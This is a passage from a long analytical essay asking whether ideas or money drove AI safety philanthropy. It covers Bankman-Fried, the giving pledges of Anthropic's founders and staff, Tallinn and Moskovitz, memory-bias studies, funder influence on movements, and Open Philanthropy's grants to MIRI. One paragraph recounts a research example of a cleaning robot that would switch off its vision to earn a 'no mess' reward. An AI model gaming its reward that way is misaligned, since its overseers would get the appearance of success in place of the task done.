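The fund's AI grants were modest by Bankman-Fried's standards. By one count, it made $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety between February and August 2022, with the full amount estimated at about $32 million. Redwood Research received $6.6 million. In September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. People who had adopted the cause for show would have had little reason to offer such prizes, though the prizes are better evidence about the fund's staff than about Bankman-Fried. FTX's collapse that November cut off promised grants and forced some recipients to return money.

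Bankman-Fried put about $500 million into Anthropic that same year, about fifteen times the higher estimate of the fund's AI safety grants. He may have thought the investment was good for safety too. But it also gave him shares that could make him richer, so it is poor evidence of what he would have sacrificed for the cause.

After Bankman-Fried's conviction in November 2023, many people doubted that he had meant anything he said about ethics. He had encouraged that doubt days after FTX collapsed, when he agreed in messages with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he said that wasn't all of it. Mounk also hedged, telling MacAskill that effective altruism had influenced Bankman-Fried's choice of career "or at least" that Bankman-Fried claimed it had.

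MacAskill said that having introduced Bankman-Fried to the movement was "a matter of great shame". He blamed the corrupting effect of power and success, and Bankman-Fried's arrogance and appetite for risk. MacAskill was assuming that Bankman-Fried had some decency to begin with, and as his friend he would look more foolish if that were false. He may still be right. As a young trader, Bankman-Fried gave away half his salary, a real sacrifice that brought him little publicity, and that is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he said as a billionaire. Although he later lied to his customers, the fraud doesn't prove that he was pretending to care about animals in 2014.

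Bankman-Fried could also have been both sincere and dangerous. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into his utilitarianism. If she was right, his ideas may help to explain his fraud as well as his donations.

The persuasion argument requires that ideas caused donors' gifts, not that the donors were good people, and that is doubtful for Bankman-Fried's 2022 grants. He ran a young company in an industry with a bad reputation, so being known as generous was very valuable to him. His early altruism was probably real, but nobody can say how much of his later giving it explains. Prosecutors also argued that he used customers' deposits for investments and donations, so some of the money may have come from people who had never been persuaded to give it.

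### What Anthropic's founders believed before 2021

Dario Amodei's interest in charity predates modern AI. In June 2010 GiveWell published his guest post about choosing where to donate for 2009, which he wrote after several long conversations with its staff. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, remembers sharing a car to an event with Amodei when both were doctoral students, and discussing on the way how to work out where a donation would help most. In 2025 Kaplan joked about the "largesse" they had to hand out as students.

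Both records concern charity in general. Amodei's earliest known views on AI risk were sceptical. On the 2011 call with Tallinn, he suggested there might be no bomb to defuse. By 2015 he was advising Open Philanthropy on AI, and in June 2016 he was the first-named author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that did much to make the subject respectable among machine-learning researchers. His co-authors included Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another future co-founder of Anthropic.

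"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly set superintelligence aside and described five ways an ordinary learning system might cause harm by accident. Its main example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it could clean faster that way. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might turn off its vision. It might also experiment dangerously, for example by touching a wet mop to an electrical socket. Amodei and Olah were at Google when the paper was written, more than four years before Anthropic was founded, so they cannot have written it to promote their company.

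The evidence is thinner for most of the other founders. Tom Brown worked with Amodei and Christiano on a 2017 paper about training AI systems from human preferences, and the paper had a safety purpose. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish are physicists whose best-known work before Anthropic, published with Brown and Amodei in 2020, measured how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. A person might do that research out of fear, ambition or curiosity. All seven later left OpenAI together and have said that safety was a main reason, but they said so as the heads of a rival company.

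Their links with effective altruism are easier to establish. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who now works there too. Ben Mann, who has been at the company since the start, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". (Anthropic does not count Mann among the seven co-founders in its legal documents, so the pledge described there does not cover him.)

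The Amodeis have since distanced themselves somewhat from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with it and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". By then Bankman-Fried had made the association embarrassing. What the founders wrote and signed before they had a company to protect is better evidence of their earlier beliefs. In Dario Amodei's case, it shows that he was concerned about AI and seriously interested in charitable giving well before he was rich.

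His route to that concern supports the argument less well. He became a machine-learning researcher between the doubts of 2011 and the 2016 paper, so his worry may have come partly from building the systems. Reading and conversation surely helped, but his work gave him evidence that Tallinn did not have in 2009.

### What the founders and employees have promised

Amodei described the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth in an essay in January 2026, though effective altruists had been discussing it since at least the previous year. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), he justified the pledge by arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That worry is about AI, but it is a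 reason to help displaced workers and the poor at least as much as to fund research on controlling machines.

Anthropic repeated the pledge on 26 October in its filing to sell shares to the public. The pledge commits 80 per cent of each founder's equity to "philanthropic causes" without specifying any. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The table values the various promises at $83 a share, the price at which the company sold its shares on 18 November.

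| Source | Promised | Handed over by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders | $112 billion | At least 4.6 million of Dario Amodei's shares (about $380 million) |
| Employees | About $20 billion | Total unknown; many cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of employees' gifts | About $46 billion | Total unknown |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Shares moved into a fund that Anthropic owns; no timetable for grants |

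Amodei's 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds are the clearest sign of a founder's gift. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found them in the filing's table of shareholdings. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership at once and later recommends where the money should go. If these shares count towards the pledge, Amodei has given a little over 2 per cent of what he promised. His shares appear in the table only because he still votes them, so the other founders may have given shares that it doesn't list. But no law requires a donor-advised fund to pay anything out in a given year, so even Amodei's gift may not have reached a working charity.

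The founders could not have given much more in the weeks since the sale because they have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year. People who worry about AI may also give to causes other than AI safety. Pollard reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one of the founders will soon donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

The founders will give up a fortune but very little control when they give their shares away. A special share gives the seven of them together 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98 per cent of his or her stake and keep a say in how the group votes. Other rich people's records give some reason to doubt that the founders will give the money away. Fortune (2026) notes critics' complaint that most signers of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to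 give away most of their wealth, have yet to follow through. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. He still expected Anthropic's founders to keep their word, asking what else they would do with so much money.

Employees may give sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity through a scheme in which the company matches their pledges, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Many of these employees have ties to effective altruism. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that nearly 30 had registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026. It also traced $401,250 in employees' donations to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom many AI safety supporters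 were backing. That is far less than employees have pledged to charity, but they have already given it.

The match makes it harder to say who is giving. It makes up about 70 per cent of the scheme's combined value, and the company pays it in new shares, which dilute everyone else's. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, therefore treats it as a cost to the owners. Most of them presumably bought shares to make money. An employee's conviction may have triggered the gift, but the persuasion argument does not cover the investors who are paying for most of it.

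The Public Benefit Fund is even further from a personal conversion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its AI safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. It suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, perhaps to soften AI's effects on jobs. The company's clearest outside spending on AI safety so far, separate from the fund, is the $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is four times what Musk promised the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

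### When the donor's money comes from AI

Bankman-Fried's money came from cryptocurrency and from his customers, while Anthropic's founders owe theirs to the technology that worried them. Some research meant to make that technology safer also helped make it profitable. In a 2017 paper by Christiano, Brown, Amodei and others, people repeatedly picked the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned its goal from their choices. The method was meant to help machines do what people want when nobody can write the goal down. Developers later used it to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots, which is much of what made them worth paying for.

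Anthropic grew in a similar way. Its founders' concern about safety helped them recruit researchers who shared it and raise early money from investors who did too, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The company then sold AI models, its value rose, and it can now pay for far more safety research than any charity could have in 2015. Its staff, many of whom joined because of its ideas about safety, will soon have money to spread them.

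Defenders can fairly say that this strengthens their account of where the money came from. Without Amodei's worry about AI there would probably be no Anthropic, so the ideas helped to create the fortune as well as the wish to give it away. But it also makes it much harder to say that ideas, and not money, explain the field's growth. Suppose the dentist who loved bees had quit dentistry to sell hives, then spent the profits teaching people to keep bees safely. Her love of bees would have come first, but the number of beekeepers in the town and the need for the lessons would both depend on how many hives she sold.

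The argument that donors were persuaded before they funded rebuts the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because he was writing about it when he had nothing to sell. A paper from 2016 can't settle whether his wealth now affects his judgment, which is a separate criticism. In March 2026 Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, the same figure the Bull Moose Project gives for promised money. By November the pledges were worth $112 billion, because investors had come to expect far more from AI. Each founder would still have about $4 billion in shares after giving away the full 80 per cent.

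The pledge may not weaken the temptation to put the company first. A selfish owner with $4 billion might be content to see growth slow, but an altruist with another $16 billion to give away has a moral reason to want a higher share price, since any rise could fund more good works. This logic, known as earning to give, can make commercial success feel like a duty. Anthropic's founders may not reason this way, and their fear of AI gives them a reason to accept slower growth, but a sincere belief in doing good protects against the temptation less than one might hope.

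Charities that expect the money also gain a financial interest in the company. Canelakes calculates that a fall in the share price between the first day of trading and the following Monday cut the estimated value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match by $12 billion. Some possible recipients also examine Anthropic's safety claims. Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of the company's safety policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the kinds of non-profits that might act as outside reviewers. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Center for AI Safety has no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

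METR's rule applies whether or not a donor is sincere. MacAskill drew a similar lesson from Bankman-Fried. He told Mounk that nobody should reason "this is a good person, so they will act well" about someone with great power and temptation, and that institutions need checks that work even if such people act badly.

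## What the donors' stories prove when set side by side

Jaan Tallinn is the only major donor whose story clearly fits all four premises about how ideas lead to a gift. Elon Musk's fits fairly well. There is too little evidence of what Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried believed about AI to judge their stories. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna seem to have given well before they felt much urgency about it. The table also covers the Atkinses, who paid for the Singularity Institute's first years, and Dario Amodei, whose early views are the best documented among Anthropic's founders.

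| Donor | First exposure | Stated conviction | First known gift | Who or what persuaded them | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Extropy chat list, by 2000 | Mostly hope; Brian wrote of the danger in October 2000 | 2000 | A circle they shared with Yudkowsky | Moderate: messages survive, but who influenced whom is unclear |
| Peter Thiel | Unknown | No clear statement of fear | Date unclear; main donor by about 2010 | Unknown | Weak |
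| Jaan Tallinn | 2007 or 2008 | Email to Yudkowsky, by early 2009 | 2009, $5,000 | A year of essays, then a long conversation | Strong |
| Elon Musk | 2012 | Television interview, June 2014 | January 2015, $10 million | Hassabis, books and a researchers' letter | Strong on dates, weaker on causes |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About 2012 | Strong concern only after about 2020 | 2015, $1.2 million with Tuna | Failed predictions about AI | Weak for belief before giving |
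| Cari Tuna | By 2015 | Urgency came years after the first grants | 2015, with Moskovitz | Colleagues and AI progress | Fairly strong, and against the argument |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Unknown | No early statement about AI | First major commitment in February 2022 | MacAskill, on giving in general | Weak |
| Dario Amodei | By 2011 | Research paper, June 2016 | Shares in donor-advised funds by 2026; causes unknown | Discussion and his own research | Strong on belief, weak on giving |

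Premise 1, that the donor was not worried about AI before encountering the ideas, fits most of the donors whose early views are on record. The Atkinses are a partial exception because they already believed in superintelligent machines when they began paying Yudkowsky, though they mostly looked forward to such machines. But few people worry about superintelligence until somebody suggests it, so critics can accept this premise without weakening their case.

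Far fewer donors satisfy premise 2, that concern came before the first gift. Tallinn and Musk do, but Tuna's own account suggests she does not, and nothing from 2015 shows that Moskovitz was worried then. Counting donors rather than dollars also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Tallinn's and Musk's first gifts totalled $10,005,000, while Moskovitz and Tuna had committed nearly $92 million by early 2019.

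Premise 3 is that reading or conversation produced the donors' concern. Tallinn read for a year, and Musk seems to have got the idea from a conversation over lunch. But Moskovitz and Tuna both credit progress in AI for their concern, and Amodei's may have come partly from his own research. So in three of the five best-documented cases, the donors probably became concerned in large part through watching or building AI systems.

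Premise 4, that the concern produced the gift, is the hardest to test. It is probably true of Tallinn's $5,000 and Musk's $10 million, but less certain for Musk's payments to OpenAI. Concern about AI certainly produced Moskovitz and Tuna's early grants, but it was mainly their adviser Holden Karnofsky's concern. Bankman-Fried's commitment to charity is much better documented than any worry he had about AI, and Amodei's pledge names no causes.

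### How far to trust the accounts

Most of these accounts come from people recalling their own thinking years later, sometimes to sympathetic listeners. Tallinn told his story again in April 2026 on the podcast of the physicist Steve Hsu, who was working on a documentary about existential risk. They recorded the episode at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by Oliver Habryka's team, which Tallinn supports. Moskovitz spoke to a less friendly listener, Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who described himself as "fairly critical" of effective altruism.

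Accounts differ on what convinced Tallinn. According to Popular Science, it was Yudkowsky's essays. But Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn remained a sceptic until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in March 2009, and Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast that he was "sold" after they met. If the meeting convinced him, then he was persuaded in person by Yudkowsky, an employee of the charity, shortly before he wrote it a cheque.

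The email Tallinn sent before the meeting mostly settles the matter, because he had already stated his agreement in it. The essays probably convinced him that the problem was real, and the meeting probably convinced him to do something about it. Without the email, choosing between the accounts would be very hard.

Research on memory gives good reason to prefer documents like this. In May 2016, during the US presidential campaign, psychologists asked 602 American adults to rate four candidates from 0 to 100. Just before the election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to recall their May ratings. Their current ratings predicted these memories better than their actual May ratings did, with weights of 0.58 and 0.37 in a calculation that used both. Democrats who had not backed Hillary Clinton in the primaries, for example, gave her an average of 42 in May and 51 in the autumn, and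 remembered giving her 47.

People who were surer of their memories showed the bias more strongly. When the researchers later explained the bias to those still taking part, only 24 per cent said it might have affected them.

Experiments with students found a similar pattern. Grand Valley State University describes one in which students read articles that supported or opposed their beliefs. Those who read opposing articles moved towards the middle of a nine-point scale, but when they tried to recall their beliefs from two months earlier, their answers were much closer to their new beliefs.

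Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, tested whether people match their memory of an old belief to the current belief they have just stated. They recruited 166 students with firm views on whether television violence causes real violence and had them read about 1,800 words of evidence against those views. Students who recalled their old belief before stating their current one remembered it no more accurately than students who stated their current belief first. A third group, reminded of their original answers, changed their minds less, perhaps because they wanted to seem consistent. A donor whose gifts are public gets such reminders all the time, which may make it harder to abandon the cause.

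These studies covered weeks or months and fairly ordinary opinions, so they can't show exactly how Moskovitz misremembers 2015. They do suggest which parts of a donor's story to trust. People who misremember their old opinions usually underestimate how much they have changed, so a donor who made this mistake would tend to recall having always been somewhat worried. Moskovitz recalls dismissing the danger as science fiction, and Tuna recalls lacking her colleagues' urgency. Both memories go against the usual mistake, which makes them more believable. But people who expect to have changed, for instance after a self-improvement course, are more inclined to remember their past selves as different, and someone who tells a conversion story may also expect to have changed.

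The bias is a particular problem for premise 2, because a donor who gave in 2015 and became seriously worried in 2018 might honestly remember being worried all along. Documents from before the gift are therefore the best evidence for the order of events, and only Tallinn and Musk left clear ones.

People remember simple facts better than they remember how strongly they felt. About nine in ten Democrats in the election study correctly recalled whether they had backed Clinton in May. So Tallinn is very unlikely to be wrong about whose essays he read, although he told Hsu's listeners that he wasn't sure whether he had found them in 2007 or 2008.

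### The people who heard the argument and did not give

Even if every donor's conversion story were accurate, the stories would leave out most of the people who heard the argument. Interviewers ask donors why they were convinced, but hardly anyone asks wealthy people why they heard the argument and still gave their money to something else, such as an art museum.

Suppose that 1,000 wealthy people hear the case for AI risk and five of them give. All five say, truthfully, that the argument convinced them. Anyone who reads only their stories will think the argument is powerful, but the other 995 heard it and gave nothing. Tallinn probably had a similar experience with about a thousand billionaires.

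To find out how many gifts the argument caused, researchers would need another 1,000 similar people who never heard it. If none of them gave to AI safety, the argument probably caused all five gifts in the first group. If four of them gave anyway, perhaps because a friend asked, it caused only about one. The five donors might tell the same story in either case.

Suppose that 20 of the original 1,000 had close friends who worried about AI, and that four of the five donors were among those 20. One in five people with such friends gave, compared with one in 980 of the others, so people with worried friends were almost 200 times as likely to give. The donors might still be right that they would never have given without the argument, but it would rarely have been enough if they hadn't had such friends. Or the friends may have made little difference, and people who enjoy strange ideas may tend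 both to make such friends and to give to such causes.

Nobody seems to have collected this kind of information about real donors. The best substitute is the statements of a few famous executives who knew of the worry and rejected it publicly or, by some accounts, privately. Jeff Bezos said in 2023 that powerful AI tools were much more likely to help and save people than to destroy them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

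Larry Page rejected the argument for a different reason. He had heard it from Musk many times and, by several accounts, accepted that AI might replace humanity but regarded this as the next step in evolution. More evidence that AI was dangerous would probably not have made him a donor, because he and Musk disagreed about whether the outcome would be bad. Tallinn told Hsu that a well-known AI researcher had advised him not to worry because humans were a "disposable species". The case for funding AI safety depends on a moral judgment as well as a prediction, and a few well-informed people reject that judgment.

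Mark Zuckerberg is a useful comparison with Moskovitz, his Harvard roommate, because both men owe their fortunes to Facebook. Zuckerberg knew about the worry over AI. In 2014, according to the journalist Cade Metz, he invited Musk to meet him and some Facebook researchers, hoping to get Musk to tone down his warnings. In 2016, Zuckerberg publicly dismissed the fear, while Open Philanthropy was making AI risk a priority with Moskovitz's money.

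The two men may have disagreed less than this suggests, since Moskovitz still thought around 2019 that language models would never scale. But their positions were very different. Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008, and he and Tuna had given advisers a great deal of freedom to choose causes, so his first grants did not require him to find the argument convincing. Zuckerberg ran a company that was developing AI and, by Metz's account, did not want lawmakers to think it would do the world harm, which may be partly why he rejected the argument.

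Cases like these somewhat support the defenders' case. If fear of AI came naturally to billionaires, or served their interests as a class, one would expect far more of them to fund AI safety. Having money and hearing the argument are plainly not enough to make someone a donor. But something else must explain who gave, and the most likely explanations, temperament and social circle, support the critics' case.

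Most of the donors came across the ideas through people they knew or were likely to meet. Musk and Hassabis met through Thiel's circle, and Moskovitz and Tuna were already donating in circles close to effective altruists. Critics can reasonably say that a small, well-connected group found sympathetic rich people nearby. Tallinn is the important exception because he found the essays on his own. But few people would then spend a year reading them, which suggests he had an unusual temperament.

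Tallinn offered Hsu's audience several explanations for why well-informed people dismiss the danger. Some have a financial interest in doing so, some cannot imagine a machine competent enough to be dangerous, and some, including friends of his, have built their public identity on dismissing the danger. He may be right about many of them, but his explanations all assume that the person is wrong. They don't account for someone who understands the argument and has a good objection to it, as Amodei may have had in 2011. They also apply to believers, since a donor can build an identity on AI risk too.

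### Donors with shares in AI companies

Financial interest might also explain why some donors believed the argument. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Musk and Bankman-Fried all invested in AI companies, and a warning that AI will be immensely powerful can make such companies look valuable. But the dates do not support this explanation for the first gifts, at least those from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Tallinn gave to the Singularity Institute in 2009, before DeepMind existed. He invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Anthropic says he led its first round, a $124 million deal that MergerLinks (2021) dates to 28 May 2021. He had been giving to AI safety for 12 years by then.

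Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in the same round, six years after his and Tuna's first AI grant. He had been investing in AI since 2012, so one of his stakes came before the grants. But a share in a start-up such as Vicarious gave him little obvious reason to fund research into AI's dangers.

Musk invested in DeepMind before he gave to the Future of Life Institute, though he said he invested to watch the technology. Bankman-Fried made his big investment and his big commitment to AI safety in the same year, so we can learn little from the order in his case. FTX's $500 million stake in Anthropic later sold for $884 million, but he did not keep the profit. According to Fortune (2025), the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

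A financial stake acquired too late to cause a belief can still help preserve it, or discourage the believer from criticising the company. By November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, Moskovitz's stake was probably worth billions. Tallinn told Hsu's audience that AI executives also have a commercial reason to admit the danger. He said talented researchers know that AI could get out of hand, so they are less willing to work for a leader who denies it. He suggested this might help explain why Zuckerberg had to pay billions to recruit them. If he is right, concern about safety can be good for business, which also benefits safety-minded investors.

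Tallinn told Semafor that he invested to "displace money that doesn't care". This argument works only if the company would have raised the money anyway. He has said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and the list of Anthropic's first investors gives this some support. It includes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who worries mostly about people misusing AI and has argued that the United States should race China to build it.

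He has also defended the shares as a way to pay for his philanthropy. If AI advances quickly, his shares should rise and he can give more, just when he thinks the world most needs AI safety work. He accepts that the plan works badly if dangerous AI arrives before he can sell, and he has called the objection to his investing fair. It was possible to take the danger seriously and still refuse to invest, as the LessWrong writer Wei Dai did when offered a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

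Replacing careless investors gave Tallinn less influence than he had hoped. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. According to Semafor, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of the Singularity Institute, to join the board instead. Staying off the board probably left him freer to criticise Anthropic, but he also gave up some of the influence that might have justified investing. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". In 2026 he told Hsu that he had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to hold back its powerful Mythos model.

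Moskovitz is uneasy about his investment too. Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times article in which he says he and Tuna invested "to promote safety". According to the article, he has repeatedly worried on social media that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control.

Both men have said things that a purely self-interested shareholder would probably avoid. Tallinn told Semafor that governments should limit the computing power companies may use to train new models, which would restrict Anthropic. This isn't perfect proof of sincerity, because a limit might protect established companies from new rivals, but he also said he wasn't sure anyone should be doing what Anthropic does.

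### Whether AI progress did the persuading

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that AI progress drives interest in funding AI safety, a cause that neither side emphasises. In his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he argued that the two cannot be separated: "No progress, no real interest in safety issues." If he is right, funding for AI safety depends mostly on advances in the technology, whatever donors have read.

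Cowen's claim is too strong for the earliest donors. The Atkinses were paying Yudkowsky in 2000, long before anything like modern AI. Tallinn found the essays years before IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and even longer before AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. But these donors gave small amounts. Cowen wrote of "real" interest, and the larger sums fit his claim much better. A year after Google bought DeepMind, Musk gave $10 million. Progress in AI also helped persuade Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Tuna.

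AI progress cannot be the whole explanation, since Bezos and Huang saw it too and stayed calm. Better chatbots could just as easily have made Moskovitz worry about unemployment. But he had already heard the argument about losing control of AI, which helped him understand why his failed predictions mattered. The argument and the progress together probably persuaded him and Tuna, with the early grants paying for colleagues who kept raising the subject.

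The ideas may also have helped cause the progress. Cowen was responding to a LessWrong comment by Habryka and Ben Pace, who wrote that people concerned with AI alignment had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought this had probably made powerful AI arrive sooner. If so, some of the people the ideas persuaded early helped build the systems that later alarmed Moskovitz and Tuna.

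Tallinn disputes part of this. He says critics are wrong to think AI would have come much more slowly without his investments, because other investors would have provided the money. He may be right about the money, but Anthropic might not exist if its founders hadn't worried about safety.

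## How sincere donors can still select ideas, and the case of MIRI

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about what to do, so donors who share their fear still have to choose whom to fund. If donors favour one kind of research for long enough, it will probably outgrow the others, even if the donors came to fear AI honestly.

Noam Chomsky, the linguist and political critic, made a similar point about journalists in a BBC interview in February 1996. He argued that the big news organisations keep debate within narrow limits. His interviewer, Andrew Marr, took this to mean that journalists like him censored themselves, and asked how Chomsky could know that. Chomsky replied that he was sure Marr believed everything he said, but that "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting".

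Chomsky had in mind a filter that starts at school and continues through a career. His example was a graduate school reference mentioning that the applicant doesn't get along well with colleagues. Such a filter can work without anyone lying or giving orders. The people who pass through it say what they think, and their employers like to hear it. Marr became editor of the *Independent* that same year, as Sinclair notes in *Uncovering the ignorance of the BBC’s big beasts*.

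Sinclair thinks Chomsky easily won the argument, but Marr had a fair reply: he knew plenty of awkward journalists, and British newspapers held a wide range of views. Chomsky's claim is also hard to test, because one could say the same of anyone with a good job, including Chomsky himself, a professor whom the BBC had invited to speak. To find out whether there is a filter, one would have to find equally able people with different beliefs and see what became of them.

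Selecting people for a belief doesn't make the belief false either. A hospital hires surgeons who believe in washing their hands and would turn away one who didn't. The surgeons are sincere and correct, even though the hospital selected them for their belief.

### How an honest preference adds up

Suppose two research programmes on AI safety start with ten people each. A donor reads the work of both, honestly finds one more promising and funds it. That programme grows by 40 per cent a year, while the other relies on small gifts and grows by 10 per cent. After four years they have about 38 and 15 people, and after eight years about 148 and 21. In the eighth year, the funded programme adds about 42 people, twice as many as the other has in total.

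The donor in this example sincerely believes in the work, and so do the 148 people doing it. But a newcomer who asked everyone in the field which programme was better would find about seven in eight of them working on the same one, and might mistake that for expert judgement. A second donor looking for advisers would probably find them in the larger programme too. If the first donor had preferred the other programme, the numbers would be reversed, even though everyone would have read the same arguments.

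The example assumes that the donor's money causes the whole difference in growth. A real programme might also grow faster because its research works better, or because companies want to hire the people it trains. A donor who spots such a programme early can appear to have caused growth that would have happened anyway.

### A radical fund and the civil rights movement

There is historical evidence that well-meaning funders can change what a movement works on. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis compared the archives of the NAACP, the leading American civil rights organisation, with those of the American Fund for Public Service, its biggest funder in the 1920s and 1930s.

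The people behind the fund were idealists. Charles Garland at first refused his million-dollar inheritance because he objected to the economic system that had produced it. He then gave the money to radical causes. The directors of the Garland Fund, as most people called it, worked without pay, and Garland told them not to use the money to control any group's policy.

At the time, the NAACP cared most about lynching and mob violence. Francis read its board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they dealt with violence, education, labour and voting. Violence was the most frequent topic every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. The fund's first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, supported its campaign for a federal law against lynching. But in May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to back only projects that they or their committees sponsored.

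James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the fund's only black director, had written a report in 1924 that put the campaign against lynching first among five recommendations and fairer school funding last. The fund's committee reversed much of this. Its 1929 plan, for about $300,000, allotted $10,000 to the campaign against lynching, the smallest item in the budget. In 1930 the board voted six to five for a cheaper plan that dropped the campaign against violence. The board promised $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing. The Depression then shrank the fund, and the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided to concentrate the remaining $10,000 on education. That work led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

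Francis calls this "movement capture". Her best evidence is letters from March 1930. In them, Walter White of the NAACP asked the fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, to say specifically what he wanted, and added, "I will give you what you want." White sent a draft two weeks later and said he had "no pride of authorship". Francis also reads White's slow replies as deliberate resistance. That reading is less certain, because people are often slow to answer letters.

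The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagrees with Francis about who changed whom. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, recalls once arguing that the NAACP had co-opted the fund. He now prefers to call the relationship "mutual remaking", because the fund brought black organisations and labour unions into contact and each learned from the other. He also points out that a growing share of the grants went to projects sponsored by insiders. The fund had almost no staff and relied on the expertise of its directors, who knew most about the causes they belonged to.

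In both accounts the fund changed the movement, and neither account depends on the directors having faked their politics. The result was not necessarily bad. Francis herself thinks *Brown* would never have happened without the fund's money, but she objects that the NAACP's leaders had wanted to fight for something else first.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

The Garland Fund persuaded an organisation it liked to change its plans, whereas Open Philanthropy mostly left MIRI's plans alone and gave far more money to other people.

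MIRI had helped persuade Open Philanthropy that AI was dangerous. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that its conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate the risk and eventually make it a priority. It also credited MIRI with writing in depth about the problem of giving machines human values as early as 2001, when very few others did. MIRI also reached donors indirectly through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which influenced both Musk and Karnofsky. According to Campos and Schiff, the book drew largely on ideas from MIRI and from Bostrom's own institute.

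Open Philanthropy nevertheless had strong doubts about MIRI's research four years after Karnofsky advised donors not to support MIRI. It gave MIRI more grants after early 2019, but those up to then included the following:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support for a year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Helping programmers retrain for AI safety |
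| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) gives the date of the first grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that the funder kept that grant small because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018), the retraining money paid for stipends so that people could leave their jobs and work on safety full-time. A committee for supporting effective altruist organisations handled the last grant, which Open Philanthropy presented as a supplement to the 2017 grant.

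These grants total about $7.1 million. By the time it made the last one, Open Philanthropy had committed nearly $92 million to four other recipients, including $30 million to OpenAI.

### The 2016 review

Before making its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy put unusual effort into assessing the quality of MIRI's research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher might achieve.

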